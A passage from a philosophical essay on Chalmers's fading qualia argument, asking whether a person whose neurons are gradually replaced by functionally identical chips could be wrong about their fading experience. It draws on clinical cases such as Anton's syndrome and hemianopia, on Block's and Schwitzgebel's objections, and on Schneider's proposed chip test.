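Other philosophers think that an experience and a judgement about it are not fully separate. Macpherson proposes that when a person introspects and judges "I am having a visual experience", the experience is literally part of the judgement. A patient with no visual experience therefore can't make that judgement. She instead makes what Macpherson calls a "pseudo-judgement", which she can't tell apart from a real one by reflecting on it.

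Macpherson uses this to answer the sceptic. A very drunk person may be unable to tell that he isn't sober, but it doesn't follow that a sober person can't tell that she is sober. Likewise, the patient can't tell that she lacks visual experience, but a sighted person can still know that she has it.

But her theory doesn't rule out Joe. Macpherson mentions, but doesn't endorse, an extended version that covers particular experiences such as red. On that version, Joe can't judge that he is experiencing bright red, because he has no such experience to form part of the judgement. Instead he makes a pseudo-judgement, which has the same effects on what he says. If the noticing premise covers only genuine judgements, Joe doesn't violate it, so it can't be used to show that he is impossible. To exclude him, Chalmers would need to add that rational people don't make pseudo-judgements about their experience,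 which is again a claim about how the world happens to work.

The theory also leaves room for self-blindness. Macpherson says it doesn't guarantee that a person who has an experience will judge that they have it. In 2003, Chalmers developed a related account in which some beliefs contain the experiences they are about and so can't be wrong. But as Shiller notes in *Hidden Qualia*, Chalmers thought a person could still mistakenly believe that they were *not* having a certain experience.

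### Experience that depends on representing oneself as seeing

Higher-order theories instead explain conscious experience in terms of a person's awareness of their own mental states. A first-order state represents something in the world, such as a red shirt, while a higher-order state represents one of the person's own mental states, such as seeing a red shirt. According to these theories, seeing the shirt is a conscious experience only if the person is aware, in some suitable way, of seeing it.

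The two levels might not match. Suppose someone's visual system represents red, but they represent themselves as seeing blue. Lau and Brown, in *The Emperor's New Phenomenology?*, describe the view of the philosopher David Rosenthal and others that the higher-order state determines what the experience is like, so the person experiences blue. On this view, a person who represents themselves as seeing red in the right way experiences red even if they have no first-order visual state at all.

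On such a theory, a patient with Anton's syndrome might be right about her experience. If H.S. represented herself as seeing scissors, she may thereby have had a visual experience of scissors, although she was blind and no scissors were there. Whether she did depends on what counts as a suitable way of representing oneself as seeing. Merely working out from the doctor's questions that she must be seeing something would probably not qualify.

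Lau and Brown argue that experience sometimes occurs when the first-order state is missing or inadequate. One example is a rare form of Charles Bonnet syndrome, in which people have vivid hallucinations despite damage to the primary visual cortex. These patients are mostly clear-headed and know that they are hallucinating, so Lau and Brown see no reason to doubt their descriptions. But the case supports a higher-order theory only if first-order visual states require the primary visual cortex. Lau and Brown adopt that assumption partly because Block, their main opponent, favours it, and a critic could reject it.

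Their other main case is an experiment by Dobromir Rahnev and colleagues. The researchers showed striped patches that were high in contrast where people were not attending and low in contrast where they were, so that sensitivity, or d′, was the same in both places. People said "yes, I see it" more often for the unattended patches, and in a separate task rated them more visible. Lau and Brown take this to mean that the experience was stronger although the visual signal was not. But people may just have been readier to say yes. The effect persisted in a follow-up study in which participants learned after each trial whether they had been right, which should have discouraged a deliberate bias but might not have removed an unintended one.

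Block objects that the higher-order theory undermines itself. It was originally meant to explain how a perceptual state becomes conscious, but when the higher-order state is empty, there is no perceptual state to become conscious.

If a higher-order theory is true, Joe's mistake may well be impossible. Joe has the same organization as the original person, so if organization determines how he represents himself, he represents himself as seeing bright red and therefore experiences bright red. But an opponent who thinks that only neurons can support experience will say that the higher-order state must be made of neurons too. The theory therefore rules out fading only for someone who already accepts that organization is what matters at the higher level, which is a large part of what Chalmers set out to show.

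### Experiences hidden from belief

Shiller assumes the opposite, that beliefs about an experience play no part in making it what it is. He argues that people may then have "hidden qualia", experiences that introspection never leads them to form beliefs about. Such an experience could be as vivid as any other.

One of his arguments for this possibility concerns attention. Someone absorbed in a lecture may be hearing the air conditioning without forming any belief about how it sounds. They could attend to it with some effort, and other experiences might take more. Shiller thinks it would be arbitrary to say that experiences can be hidden up to a certain point but never completely. He also argues that if a mouse feels pain but has no concept of an experience, it can't have beliefs about its pain, so some experiences exist without such beliefs. A defender of the noticing premise can accept this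 example, because the premise is about rational subjects with the right concepts. The argument from attention is a more serious challenge to the premise, although anyone who thinks that people experience only what they attend to will deny that the absorbed listener experiences the sound.

Shiller goes on to argue that people probably do have hidden experiences. Natural selection gave humans good but limited eyesight, and he sees no reason why it should have given them perfect introspection. He then lists five places where hidden experiences might occur:

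- in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps control movement, which contains a large share of the brain's neurons
- in both hemispheres at once, so that each has its own copy of some experiences
- in the random firing of neurons, which might produce something like the crackle of a radio
- in deep sleep, when neurons remain active
- in the background all the time, so that nobody would ever notice a change

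None of these is likely on its own, but Shiller argues that at least one of them probably exists. If someone gave each a chance of one in ten, and the five were independent, the chance of at least one would be about 41 per cent. They don't seem to be independent, though, because all five require that experience can occur without any link to belief. If it can't, none of them exists. The chance of at least one is therefore lower than this calculation suggests.

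Shiller's more general point is harder to dismiss. People learned what experience is from examples they could introspect, so it is no surprise that they can introspect every experience they know about, and this can't show that there are no others. This weakens the evidence for Chalmers's detectability principle, since anyone testing it against their own experience will find only cases that confirm it.

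Chalmers has a reply to the cerebellum case. The cerebellum has few connections to the parts of the brain that form beliefs, so a difference in organization would explain why any experiences it had were hidden. Joe's visual system, by contrast, is connected to the rest of his brain just as it was before the chips went in. Hidden experiences would also be ones that a person has without believing they have them, which gives no reason to think that someone could wrongly believe they were experiencing bright red.

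### The pain-pleasure chamber

Shabasson (2024), in *Having Experience and Knowing Experience*, argues that there is no coherent way to connect an experience with a person's knowledge of it. He argues from a dilemma about whether people can be wrong about their experience. Shabasson is an illusionist, someone who thinks that experience in the philosophers' sense only seems to exist.

Suppose first that an experience can differ from how the person is aware of it. Shabasson describes a chamber that alters a person's brain for ten minutes. On one setting the person is in agony but is aware of it as intense pleasure, and later remembers it as pleasure. On the other they are in bliss but are aware of it as agony. He expects you to choose the first setting, because you care only about how the experience seems to you. The agony then makes no difference to what the ten minutes are like. But an experience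 was supposed to be whatever makes it like something to be you, and on this account experiences no longer play that role.

If Shabasson is right, Joe is not as badly off as Chalmers supposes. A twinge that seems to him like a throbbing headache would be a headache in every way that matters to him. Some people will still hesitate over the choice. The pleasant memories and cheerful reports are reasons to choose the first setting whatever the ten minutes were like, but someone who thinks agony is bad even when misperceived may refuse to enter the chamber on that setting. Others will conclude that the description makes no sense, as would philosophers who think people can't be wrong about their pain.

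A higher-order theorist could accept Shabasson's choice without becoming an illusionist by saying that the person's awareness of pleasure *is* the pleasant experience. Shabasson objects that awareness has to be of something, and that without a separate experience it would be about nothing. The higher-order theorist can reply that people often represent things that don't exist.

Shabasson argues that if people can't be wrong about their experience, then knowing about an experience is part of what an experience is, so any definition of experience would have to mention knowledge of experience. He compares this to defining a cow as something that Prince Charles knows to be a cow, which doesn't help anyone find out whether an animal is a cow.

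This half of the dilemma is less convincing. A thing can necessarily have a property that isn't part of its definition. A triangle is a figure with three straight sides, and it necessarily has three angles, but its definition needn't mention them. Experience might likewise have a nature that guarantees a rational subject knows about it. Shabasson has shown at most that this guarantee can't define experience.

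Chalmers's two principles allow exceptions, so he doesn't need to claim that people can't be wrong about their experience. Only the chamber half of the dilemma affects him. The chamber gives him a reason to call Joe's condition doubtful as well as unusual, because it isn't clear what the pale experience would contribute to Joe's life if Joe were never aware of it as pale.

### Looking through experience

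When people try to examine their experience of a blue sky, they usually end up examining the blue of the sky and don't seem to find a second, mental blue. Philosophers call this the transparency of experience. Mogensen uses a modest version of the idea, that it is at least rare or difficult to notice features of an experience other than what it represents.

If that is correct, it would be baffling for Joe to be wrong about what his experience represents, for example if it represented the uniforms as pink while he believed it represented them as red. But if his experience differed from the original person's in some way other than what it represents, his failure to notice "would hardly be baffling or extraordinary".

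Mogensen gives an example of how something could fade without any change in what it represents. Someone writes a sentence about a person's bright yellow socks over and over, pressing the pencil more lightly each time. The writing gets fainter, but the socks it describes are just as bright in the last legible sentence as in the first. Joe's experience might weaken in the same way, and represent bright red uniforms until it was too weak to represent anything, in which case he would not be wrong about the colours.

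Chalmers describes Joe as experiencing pink, and the noticing premise is most plausible for a difference like that. An opponent can reject this description, but then has the difficulty of saying whether the weakening makes any difference to what Joe's experience is like. If it makes none, his experience stays vivid and then vanishes all at once. Chalmers regards such a sudden disappearance as very implausible, while Mogensen thinks the pencil marks show that it needn't be mysterious. If the weakening does make a difference, then experience can fade in a respect that introspection is poorly suited to detect, and people's correct reports of colours and pains are weak evidence about that kind of fading.

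### A voice that says otherwise

Chalmers describes Joe as sincerely believing what he says, whereas Searle imagined a patient who doesn't. As silicon gradually replaces the patient's brain, he finds that his field of experience is shrinking and that he is losing control of what he does. Doctors hold up a red object and ask what he sees. He wants to cry out that he is going blind, but he hears his own voice say, "I see a red object in front of me." Eventually he has no experience left, though his behaviour has not changed.

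This patient knows his experience is fading, and only his speech is wrong, so he is consistent with the noticing premise. If he were possible, someone could accept the premise and still hold that a silicon copy of a person has no experience, because the people halfway through the replacement wouldn't be mistaken about their own experience.

Chalmers replies, as he does about Joe, that the system has no room for new thoughts. The remaining neurons can't supply them, and he is sure Searle doesn't mean that the chips do. The only other source would be an interaction between neurons and chips that never shows up in the processing, which Chalmers regards as magic. The patient's thoughts would have to change from "Nice basketball game" to "I seem to be stuck in a bad horror movie!" while the processing in his head stayed the same.

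A critic might answer that beliefs depend on biochemistry just as experiences do. That could explain why the patient would lose beliefs as his neurons disappeared. It is much harder to see how replacing neurons with something that can't support thought would give him new ones, such as the horrified realization that he is going blind.

A smaller change in belief may be possible. If an experience can be part of a judgement about it, then Joe's thought "My experience is like *this*" contains his experience of pale pink, and is true. He still couldn't judge that the colours had changed. He could therefore be right about his experience at every moment of the game and still tell his friends how bright the uniforms are.

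## Do the human cases carry over to a brain whose functions are intact?

Unlike the patients described so far, who had all lost some ability, Joe has lost none. Chalmers can therefore attribute every patient's mistake to damage and say that it tells us little about Joe. His critics answer that he has no neutral way to decide what counts as damage, and that by a fair standard Joe is damaged too.

### What the word "rational" can exclude

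Chalmers himself raises the problem of blindness denial. People who deny their blindness believe they have visual experiences when they probably have none, so they seem to show that a conscious person can be badly wrong about their own experience. He answers that these people are not fully rational, whereas Joe's beliefs follow sensibly from one another, no psychiatric disorder biases his thinking, and he does not confabulate.

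This works for most patients with Anton's syndrome, who were confused or had poor memories, but badly for people who have lost only part of their sight. Among the stroke patients Klingbeil and colleagues tested, those who had not noticed losing half of their visual field seemed to reason as well as those who had. As far as anyone can tell, the unaware patients' beliefs fitted together normally. They lacked a piece of evidence, and many people in their position change their minds once a doctor supplies it.

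Chalmers gives three descriptions of the beings who he says cannot be badly wrong about their experience. They are "fully rational", their "cognitive mechanisms are unimpaired", and they have "no functional pathology". These descriptions differ in strength, so which human cases count against him depends on which one he relies on.

| | Fully rational | Cognitive mechanisms unimpaired | No functional pathology |
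|---|---|---|---|
| Most patients with Anton's syndrome | No | No | No |
| Clear-headed people unaware of hemianopia | Apparently | Disputed | No |
| People unaware of a gap due to macular degeneration | Apparently | Apparently, since the damage is in the eye | No |
| People who missed the grey in virtual reality | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Joe, as Chalmers describes him | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If rationality were enough to prevent false beliefs about one's own experience, people with unnoticed hemianopia would be exceptions, provided that they have a false belief about their experience and not just about their eyesight. If unimpaired thinking were enough, some people with macular degeneration might be exceptions, unless their brains fill the gap with experience. To exclude all the patients, Chalmers needs the strongest description, "no functional pathology". The people in virtual reality fit every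 description, but they were not attending to the grey, and it is unclear whether their experience changed.

There is good reason to doubt that the human cases carry over to Joe. When a stroke destroys the visual cortex on one side, it removes the patient's experience of the opposite side of the visual field, and probably also the signals and expectations that would have revealed the loss. The same injury explains both the loss and the patient's mistake about it, whereas Joe has no injury to explain his mistake. But this argument succeeds only if Joe has no functional pathology.

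### Is Joe impaired?

Block (2023), in *The Border Between Seeing and Thinking*, argues that Joe does have a functional pathology because his introspection is systematically unreliable. An experience of pink normally enables a person who introspects to judge that they are experiencing pink. Joe's pale pink experience does not, and if someone asked him whether he was experiencing pink, he would insist that he wasn't. Chalmers says that Joe seems perfectly sensible in conversation, but Block replies that this is true only if one ignores that what Joe says about his own experience is false.

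Block thinks that "functional pathology" has two senses. In one sense, a person functions normally as long as the states in their head cause one another in the usual pattern, whatever those states feel like. Joe functions normally in this sense, because he has the same pattern as the original person. In the other sense, normal functioning includes the usual connection between having an experience and believing that one has it, and Joe has lost that connection. Block sees no neutral reason to prefer the sense that makes Joe healthy. The natural reason would be functionalism, the view that a state's causal role settles what it is like to be in it. But Chalmers's argument is meant to establish a form of functionalism, so he can't use it to defend a premise.

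Chalmers could drop the term and list the conditions that make introspection unreliable, such as distraction and self-deception, none of which applies to Joe. Block anticipates this reply and asks why Joe's own condition should be left off the list. He also thinks a list drawn from everyday life is a poor guide, because someone who had never heard of people who deny their own paralysis would not think to include their condition. He says researchers need to study the mechanisms by which experiences produce judgements to find out when introspection fails.

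Block's clinical evidence is denial of paralysis. These patients say they are moving an arm that they can see is still, so they may be experiencing a motionless arm while saying that it moves. But in all the videos Block has seen, no examiner asked a patient who was trying to move whether they were *experiencing* the movement. Some patients may experience movement, as Jenkinson and Fotopoulou suggest, and so be right about their experience.

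Block concedes that these patients are irrational in one respect, because they fall when they try to walk on a leg they don't know is paralysed. But he denies that a failure of introspection has to involve this kind of irrationality. Rationality depends on the mechanisms for reasoning, evaluating and deciding, and he argues throughout his book that perception differs in kind from thought. A break between perception and thought could therefore leave those mechanisms intact. Unnoticed hemianopia is a better example than paralysis, since clear-headed people can have it.

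Even so, a neurologist could find something wrong with how each of these patients' brains handles information, but nothing wrong with how Joe's does. A defender of Chalmers could therefore drop pathology from the premise and say that whenever a conscious person is badly wrong about their experience, something in their processing explains the mistake. This also covers healthy people, who misjudge their experience through inattention or by inferring it from what they know. Joe would be the only exception. Mogensen thinks Block's objection is fair and that Chalmers's assumptions about introspection need a firmer basis, but he finds Joe's condition so bizarre that he wouldn't be surprised if someone repaired the argument.

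### Materials that make a difference

Block also uses a theory he doesn't believe to show how little Joe's case can rule out. Stuart Hameroff and Roger Penrose proposed that consciousness depends on quantum processes in microtubules, tiny tubes that help cells keep their shape. Silicon chips have no microtubules, so on this theory a person would lose experience as chips replaced their neurons, while their reports stayed the same. Someone who holds the theory can accept that ordinary people, whose brains are full of microtubules, are reliable about their experience and still predict that Joe is not. Block says the same of his own, vaguer view that experience depends on something biological, perhaps on the way neurons combine electrical and chemical signals.

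Block does not appear to have changed his mind in his more recent work. According to SelfAwarePatterns' *Does consciousness require biology?* (2025), a blog post about his paper on whether consciousness needs "meat", he distinguishes the causal roles that make up a computation from the biological processes that fill them. He takes seriously the possibility that consciousness requires the processes themselves. According to the notes for a 2026 episode of the podcast Mindscape, he has long argued that consciousness involves more than function. On such a view, Joe could lose experience, because the chips fill the old roles with new processes.

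Block also doubts that chips could fill all the roles. In the worm *C. elegans*, two long neurons fire when something touches the worm harshly, which makes it escape. They also release a chemical without firing, which helps the worm sense the position of its own body. A chip that copied only the firing would leave the worm without this second ability. Block puts this doubt aside for the sake of argument, but it affects the comparison with patients. A person whose chips left out some of what their neurons did would have lost functions, and so would be another patient with brain damage, unlike Joe, whose functions are intact.

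### Is Joe harder to believe in than a patient?

The order in which the chips replace the neurons also matters. Mogensen considers a version in which the chips first replace all the neurons that process vision, and no others. If each kind of experience depends only on the neurons that process it, the person would now have no visual experience, would hear and smell the basketball game as before, and would not notice anything missing.

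A blind and oblivious Joe would be close to a person with Anton's syndrome, and Mogensen says that Chalmers needs to explain why Joe's case is so much harder to accept. Since people with the syndrome exist, calling his case absurd isn't enough.

Chalmers can answer that poor reasoning explains the syndrome in most patients, though he can't be sure that it does in all of them. He can add that the patients bump into furniture, while Joe can still name the colours of the uniforms. These differences are real, and they explain why doctors find the syndrome credible, because doctors can see what has gone wrong. But they don't show that Joe is impossible, only that his mistake would need a different explanation if he existed.

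Mogensen describes a further difference between Joe and a cortically blind patient. The rest of the patient's brain forms a coherent representation of the world that contains no visual information. Joe's chips go on supplying visual information, so his brain's representation is complete. Mogensen uses this difference to argue that Joe is not simply a person without visual experience, though he does not conclude that Joe can see. The argument helps him defend his view that Joe is neither clearly conscious nor clearly unconscious.

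### An introspection module with unchanged input

Schwitzgebel offered an explanation of Joe's mistake on his blog in 2010. One of his two objections to Chalmers was that ordinary people already make mistakes as large as Joe's. People who take the rich view of their own experience and people who take the sparse view can't both be right unless their experiences are radically different, so it isn't absurd that someone with half their neurons replaced could be badly wrong too.

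Schwitzgebel's other objection doesn't depend on how reliable people are. Suppose that introspection is done by a module near the front of the brain, which receives signals from the visual cortex at the back. If someone altered the back of the brain so that the experience there changed but the signals sent forward stayed exactly the same, the module would produce the same judgment as before. He compares this with the philosophers' story of a brain in a vat, which receives the signals it would have received from a normal body and so believes that it is walking about in the world. The brain has no evidence of its mistake, so the mistake isn't a sign of poor reasoning.

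In 2010 he applied this model to Chalmers's companion argument about experiences that change back and forth. Schwitzgebel's *An Objection to Chalmers's Fading Qualia Argument* (2024) applies it to Joe. If Joe's introspection module is still made of neurons and his visual cortex is made of chips, the module receives the signals it would have received from a vivid experience of red, so it reports one. Schwitzgebel compares Joe to a person with good eyesight who looks at a red tree through a device that turns the red light green. Unsurprisingly, that person will say the tree is green.

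Schwitzgebel admits that his model is a cartoon. The model also assumes that an experience and the judgement about it occur in different places, which some theories of self-knowledge deny. But it shows that if experience could fade while the signals stayed the same, we would expect Joe to make this mistake.

A reader of the 2010 post objected in the comments that people who miss a change in a picture could have noticed it, whereas Joe could never gain access to his faded experience. The reader accepted that Joe's case involves no contradiction, but still found it absurd. Schwitzgebel replied that he saw nothing implausible about a change that a person cannot access when the scenario is designed to conceal it.

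Joe does differ from the human cases. People in virtual reality saw the grey as soon as they looked for it, and people with hemianopia can learn about their loss from a test. Their mistakes show that people can be wrong about their experience, but not that they can be wrong with no possible way of finding out. This weakens Schwitzgebel's appeal to ordinary mistakes but not the module model, because people correct a mistake only when a signal changes, and Joe's signals never change.

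Another reader asked why undetectable changes should happen only in such strange cases and not to everyone. Chalmers raises a similar worry. The molecules in a person's neurons change constantly while the neurons keep doing the same work. If experience depended on such details, it might be changing all the time without our noticing. Block could answer that experience depends on some general biological feature, which survives when one molecule replaces another. Chalmers thinks function is the only principled place to draw the line. So far nobody has identified a biological feature that would justify drawing it elsewhere.

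### Whose reports deserve trust?

The 2024 post also considers Chalmers's intended audience, people who are unsure whether Robot, the all-silicon copy, is conscious. They must already doubt what Robot says about its experience, since otherwise they could just ask it. But Joe says exactly the same things as a result of the same pattern of processing.

Someone who trusts the original person and doubts Robot could extend their trust through the systems in between towards Robot, or extend their doubt back towards the original person. Schwitzgebel thinks these options are symmetrical, and that Chalmers has therefore given no reason to prefer either.

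Chalmers would say that Joe differs from Robot because Joe is conscious, and that there would be nobody in Robot to be wrong. That makes Joe's mistake stranger than Robot's, but his reports are no more trustworthy, because by hypothesis the same processing would have produced them if he had no experience at all. Schwitzgebel accepts something close to Chalmers's conclusion for a different reason. He thinks humans are unlikely to be one of the few species made of the right material for consciousness, given how many sophisticated species probably exist in the universe.

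### Why no observed case can meet all four conditions

These arguments would matter less if researchers could find a real Joe or show that none exists, but the four conditions prevent both. If a neurologist suspected that a patient was in Joe's condition and asked about his experience, he would say it was as full as ever. His eyesight would test as normal. Recordings of how his brain processes what he sees would also be normal if his functions were intact at a fine enough level of detail.

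The only thing she could find would be a difference in material, such as chips where there used to be neurons. To conclude that his experience was reduced, she would have to know already that this material doesn't support experience, which is what Chalmers and his opponents disagree about. The reasoning is general:

1. Researchers learn that someone has lost experience from a change in what the person says or can do, or in how their brain processes information.
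2. A person whose reports and functions are all intact shows no such change.
3. So researchers could not establish that a person with intact reports and functions had lost experience, unless they already knew that the material made a difference.

The records of real patients follow this pattern. Doctors believe H.S. had lost her ordinary sight, based on her mistaking a comb for a book. Because 75 of Fletcher and colleagues' patients failed to see a laser dot, the researchers know those patients were unaware of a gap. In each case, the evidence of a loss is also evidence that the person did not meet all four conditions.

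Joe couldn't supply the evidence himself, even afterwards. If surgeons put his neurons back, he would say that his experience had been vivid throughout, because his memories would have formed normally. Vacchablogga allows that the experience itself might give a person some evidence during the replacement. But they couldn't share this evidence with anyone else or keep it, because their later judgements would be the same whatever they had experienced.

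This limit affects Chalmers as much as his critics. He says that nothing in our acquaintance with conscious beings suggests that cases like Joe's occur. That is true, but it would be true even if they did occur, because nobody could recognize one. The same problem affects the restated premise that something in a person's processing always explains a large mistake about experience. Researchers detect such mistakes through differences in processing or ability, so every mistake they detect will come with such a difference.

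### What reliable reports can show

The main evidence for the noticing premise is that people seem reliable about their own experience, but this reliability is hard to check. Vacchablogga points out that we mostly learn what people are experiencing from what they say, so comparing their reports with their experience is circular. Checking one's own reports against one's own experience is nearly as circular.

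Vacchablogga suggests three less direct tests, which check whether people describe an experience consistently at different times, behave in ways that match their reports, and are reliable about other subjects, such as mathematics or history. Most people do fairly well on these tests, which is some evidence in their favour. But Joe would do exactly as well as the original person. His reports would be just as consistent, he would wince at the noise and hold his aching head, and he would get the same sums right.

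Even if people are reliable about their own experience, their accurate reports don't favor the principle Chalmers needs over a narrower one. His principle covers every rational subject with no functional pathology, whatever the subject is made of. The narrower one covers only beings that are and always have been made of human tissue. If someone thinks it equally likely that the broad principle is true and that only the narrow one is, the odds are 1 to 1. By Bayes' theorem, a new observation multiplies those odds by the ratio between its probability on the first view and its probability on the second. An accurate report from an ordinary human is equally probable on both views, so the ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 1 to 1 even after a million such reports.

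The patients don't change the odds either, because neither principle covers people with functional pathologies. A healthy, attentive person who was systematically wrong about their experience would count against both. Schwitzgebel's examples of ordinary mistakes therefore threaten the premise by suggesting that everyone is unreliable, but they don't support the biological view that humans are reliable and Joe is not. Block could accept that every healthy human knows their own experience well.

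The broad principle is simpler, which is some reason to favour it. But Vacchablogga notes that if simplicity supports it, one could argue directly from simplicity to functionalism and leave Joe out. It would also be odd to establish a principle about how our world happens to work by reflection alone. The philosopher Adam Pautz raised a similar point in an online discussion. Block thinks this point applies less to Chalmers, who appeals to broadly empirical considerations, than to Michael Tye, whose version of the argument rests more on intuition.

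### What each side has left

Critics can cite the patients against one source of support for the premise, the feeling that anyone thinking clearly would notice losing a large part of their experience. People with hemianopia can reason soundly and still miss such a loss. But the patients don't show that experience would fade in someone whose functions were intact, because every patient lost the functions along with the experience.

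Chalmers is still right that Joe's mistake would have no cause in his processing, unlike any mistake we know about. This point is weaker than it sounds, because nobody could have discovered a mistake of that kind.

Block also argues that a lack of precedent doesn't make Joe impossible. If Block sends himself a text message saying that he has just run out of milk, the message is evidence that he used to have some. If the world had come into existence a moment ago with all its records in place, that message and every other record of the past would be misleading. No familiar case is a precedent for such massive unreliability, but that doesn't make it impossible. Chalmers uses nearly the same example for the opposite purpose. He grants that it is logically possible for experiences to switch back and forth unnoticed, but thinks we should take this no more seriously than the idea that the world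 was created five minutes ago.

Chalmers can also argue that if a rational being could be wrong about nearly all of its experience because of the material it is made of, we need some reason to think that we are not such beings. Vacchablogga doubts that evolution provides one, since a being that was right about its experience would leave no more offspring than a functional duplicate that was wrong. On Vacchablogga's account, simplicity doesn't provide one either, because the hypothesis that our material leaves us wrong about our experience isn't especially complicated.

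Vacchablogga therefore thinks there may be a practical reason to accept the premise. Anyone developing a theory of consciousness has to rely on what people know about their own experience, so they might as well assume that such knowledge is possible. But this isn't evidence that the premise is true, and it gives nobody a good reason to have their neurons replaced. Similarly, drug developers might have to make some assumption about a drug to work on it at all, but that wouldn't make the drug safe to take.

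## Could someone test a silicon implant by introspection?

Doctors could not find Joe's loss by examining him, but the philosopher Susan Schneider has proposed asking the patient. In her "chip test", surgeons replace part of a person's brain with microchips, and the person reports whether they have lost any experience. If they report no loss, Schneider takes this as evidence that chips of that kind can support experience. The test relies on something like the noticing premise, because it works only if people who lose experience can usually tell.

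### How the test would work

In a reply on Schwitzgebel's blog, Schneider (2016) imagines a person in 2045 having their ageing brain upgraded. The person stays awake while surgeons replace a part responsible for some aspect of consciousness with a chip. If the person loses something, such as part of the visual field, Schneider thinks they "will probably notice", which would be a sign that the chip is made of the wrong stuff.

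Udell and Schwitzgebel (2020), in *Susan Schneider's Proposed Tests for AI Consciousness*, describe a more cautious version of the test. Surgeons temporarily suppress one small region of the brain and let a chip do its work while the person introspects. They stop if the person notices a loss and otherwise go on to the next region, until no neurons are left. Each chip has to be smaller than any region that a theory of consciousness treats as crucial, so that any loss would be gradual.

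People might want silicon brains because they would last longer and could be backed up. But if a silicon brain had no experience, many people would regard getting one as a form of suicide. Schneider takes this possibility seriously for two reasons. Carbon and silicon differ chemically in ways that matter to life, so they may also differ in ways that matter to consciousness. The brain also does a lot of complicated work without experience, such as working out an object's shape from the light that reaches the eyes, and a chip might do all its work that way.

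Schneider says a single failure might be the engineers' fault, so only a long run of failures would count against the material. In *Artificial You*, a recorded talk, she imagines ten years of them. She also wants neuroscientists to check the person for strange deficits of consciousness like those in Oliver Sacks's books. A success would show only that machines made of such chips could be conscious in principle, because a particular machine might still lack the right organization. In *How to Catch an AI Zombie*, her chapter on testing machines for consciousness, she concludes only that continued reports of experience "could be a reason to believe" that some machines could be conscious.

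How much the person's report is worth depends on how closely the chip copies the part it replaces.

### An exact copy

If the chip sends the rest of the brain exactly the signals that the old part would have sent, the person is a functional isomorph of their former self. Like Joe, they will say that their experience hasn't changed, whether or not it has.

Chalmers describes such an experiment in his companion argument about experiences that switch back and forth. Engineers put a silicon copy of a small neural circuit into his head, with a switch that transfers control between the two. If the neurons gave him a red experience of an apple and the chips gave him a blue one, each flip of the switch would change how the apple looked to him, but he couldn't exclaim, hesitate or even be distracted by it. Chalmers sees no point in running the experiment because "we know what the result will be".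 He would report a constant red and become even more convinced that organization determines experience. He admits that this would not be proof, but thinks the evidence would be hard to dispute.

Chalmers's opponents could easily dispute this. He knows the result in advance because his functional organization determines what he will say. His opponents can accept that too, and they would predict the same report even if his experience changed with every flip. His growing conviction wouldn't be better evidence, since the same processing would produce it in either case. His conclusion depends on the assumption that a rational person who is paying attention would notice such a change, and the experiment doesn't test that assumption.

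Schneider avoids this problem because she thinks we probably shouldn't expect chips to be functional isomorphs of what they replace. They may be faster than neurons, or crude copies of them. Her test can therefore be informative only in cases that Chalmers's thesis doesn't cover.

### A reported loss

If the copy is imperfect, the person may report a loss. Suppose a woman with a chip in her visual cortex says that she no longer sees the left side of the room. Her report could only have changed because the chip sent different signals from the ones her neurons would have sent. A stroke can have the same effect. The missing function is enough to explain her report, so the report gives no separate evidence about whether silicon can support visual experience.

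Ten years of failures would have the same weakness, even if they seemed more convincing. If experience has no effect of its own on the signals a chip sends, faulty chips would send the same wrong signals whether or not silicon supports experience, and people would report losses just as often. The failures would show that engineers had not managed to copy the function, and perhaps that nobody can copy it in silicon, which would matter to anyone thinking of replacing their brain. But they would be evidence that silicon can't support experience only if lacking experience makes a chip more likely to send the wrong signals. Someone who thinks that experience has effects of its own in the brain could believe this, but one of the worries behind the test is that a part could do all its work without experience, and someone who thinks so has much less reason to believe it.

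A person might also be wrong to report a loss. If a chip sends weaker signals than the old neurons did, the person may say an experience has gone when it has only become faint or unfamiliar. Phillips thinks people with blindsight make this mistake.

A commenter on Schneider's reply raised another possibility, that a chip might have experiences that never join those of the patient. Similarly, if the surgeon implanted a piece of a friend's brain instead, the piece might be capable of supporting experience without its experience becoming part of the patient's. Schwitzgebel agreed that a failed test doesn't rule this out, though he did not think it ruined Schneider's proposal.

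### A loss that nobody reports

With an imperfect chip, a person might also lose experience and say that nothing has changed. Schneider's own example, part of the visual field, is a poor one because many people with hemianopia don't notice that they have lost half of it. If a chip supplied neither vision nor the expectations that would reveal the loss, the patient might see no reason to stop the surgery.

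The neuroscientists Schneider wants on hand would catch many such cases. A patient who missed every light on the left in a visual field test would clearly have lost something, even if they denied it. But these tests could not detect a loss of experience that left the patient's abilities intact.

Replacing the brain gradually may make a loss harder to notice. Schneider wants small steps so that people can assess each change as it happens. Udell and Schwitzgebel reply that small steps don't guarantee against error, and that people can make mistakes more easily when they slide into them slowly. Evidence from glaucoma and slow change blindness gives their reply some support.

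Switching the chip on and off would probably work better, as switching the colour off and on did for the volunteers in virtual reality. But even a sudden, temporary loss can go unnoticed, as the epilepsy patients' brief paralysis did. So a careful experimenter would have to test the person's abilities as well as ask about their experience.

How much a report of no change is worth as evidence depends on how often people who had lost experience would report the loss. Suppose that half of them would, a little better than the rate for hemianopia soon after a stroke, and that people who had lost nothing would always report no change. One report of no change would then double the odds that no experience had been lost, and reports from ten people would multiply them by about 1,000. If 88 per cent of those who had lost something failed to notice, the highest estimate for hemianopia, ten such reports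 would multiply the odds by only about 3.6. If the chip were an exact copy, nobody could report a loss, and the odds would stay the same however many people were tested.

These calculations assume that each person has an independent chance of noticing. But a given type of chip might prevent everyone from noticing the loss, in which case ten reports would provide little more evidence than one. Nobody knows how often people would notice a loss caused by a chip, so the rate from stroke patients is only a rough guide.

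### Chips that deceive by accident

Schneider accepts that a chip could make someone falsely believe they were still having an experience. She calls this a "sham qualia chip", but thinks that systematically fooling a person about their visual experience would take a great deal of expense and effort. Medical researchers would first try to make a genuine replacement. If they failed, they might offer shams so that patients wouldn't miss what they had lost, but the researchers would know the chips were shams, and their failure would suggest that chips were the wrong material for producing experience. She jokes that people would be fooled without anyone's knowledge only in a "zombie dictatorship", and proposes a global ban on sham chips.

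Her reply answers an early version of the worry, from 2016. Schwitzgebel said then that he wasn't sure a sham chip would be harder to make than a genuine one. In their paper, he and Udell argue that even an honest engineer could produce the same result.

The paper applies Schwitzgebel's model of an introspection module to a region of the brain that supports the experience of thirst. The engineer is trying to copy how the region processes information, not to fool the person. If the chip works well, the module will receive much the same signal as before, and the person will conclude after careful reflection that they still feel thirsty. If silicon doesn't support experience, they will be wrong.

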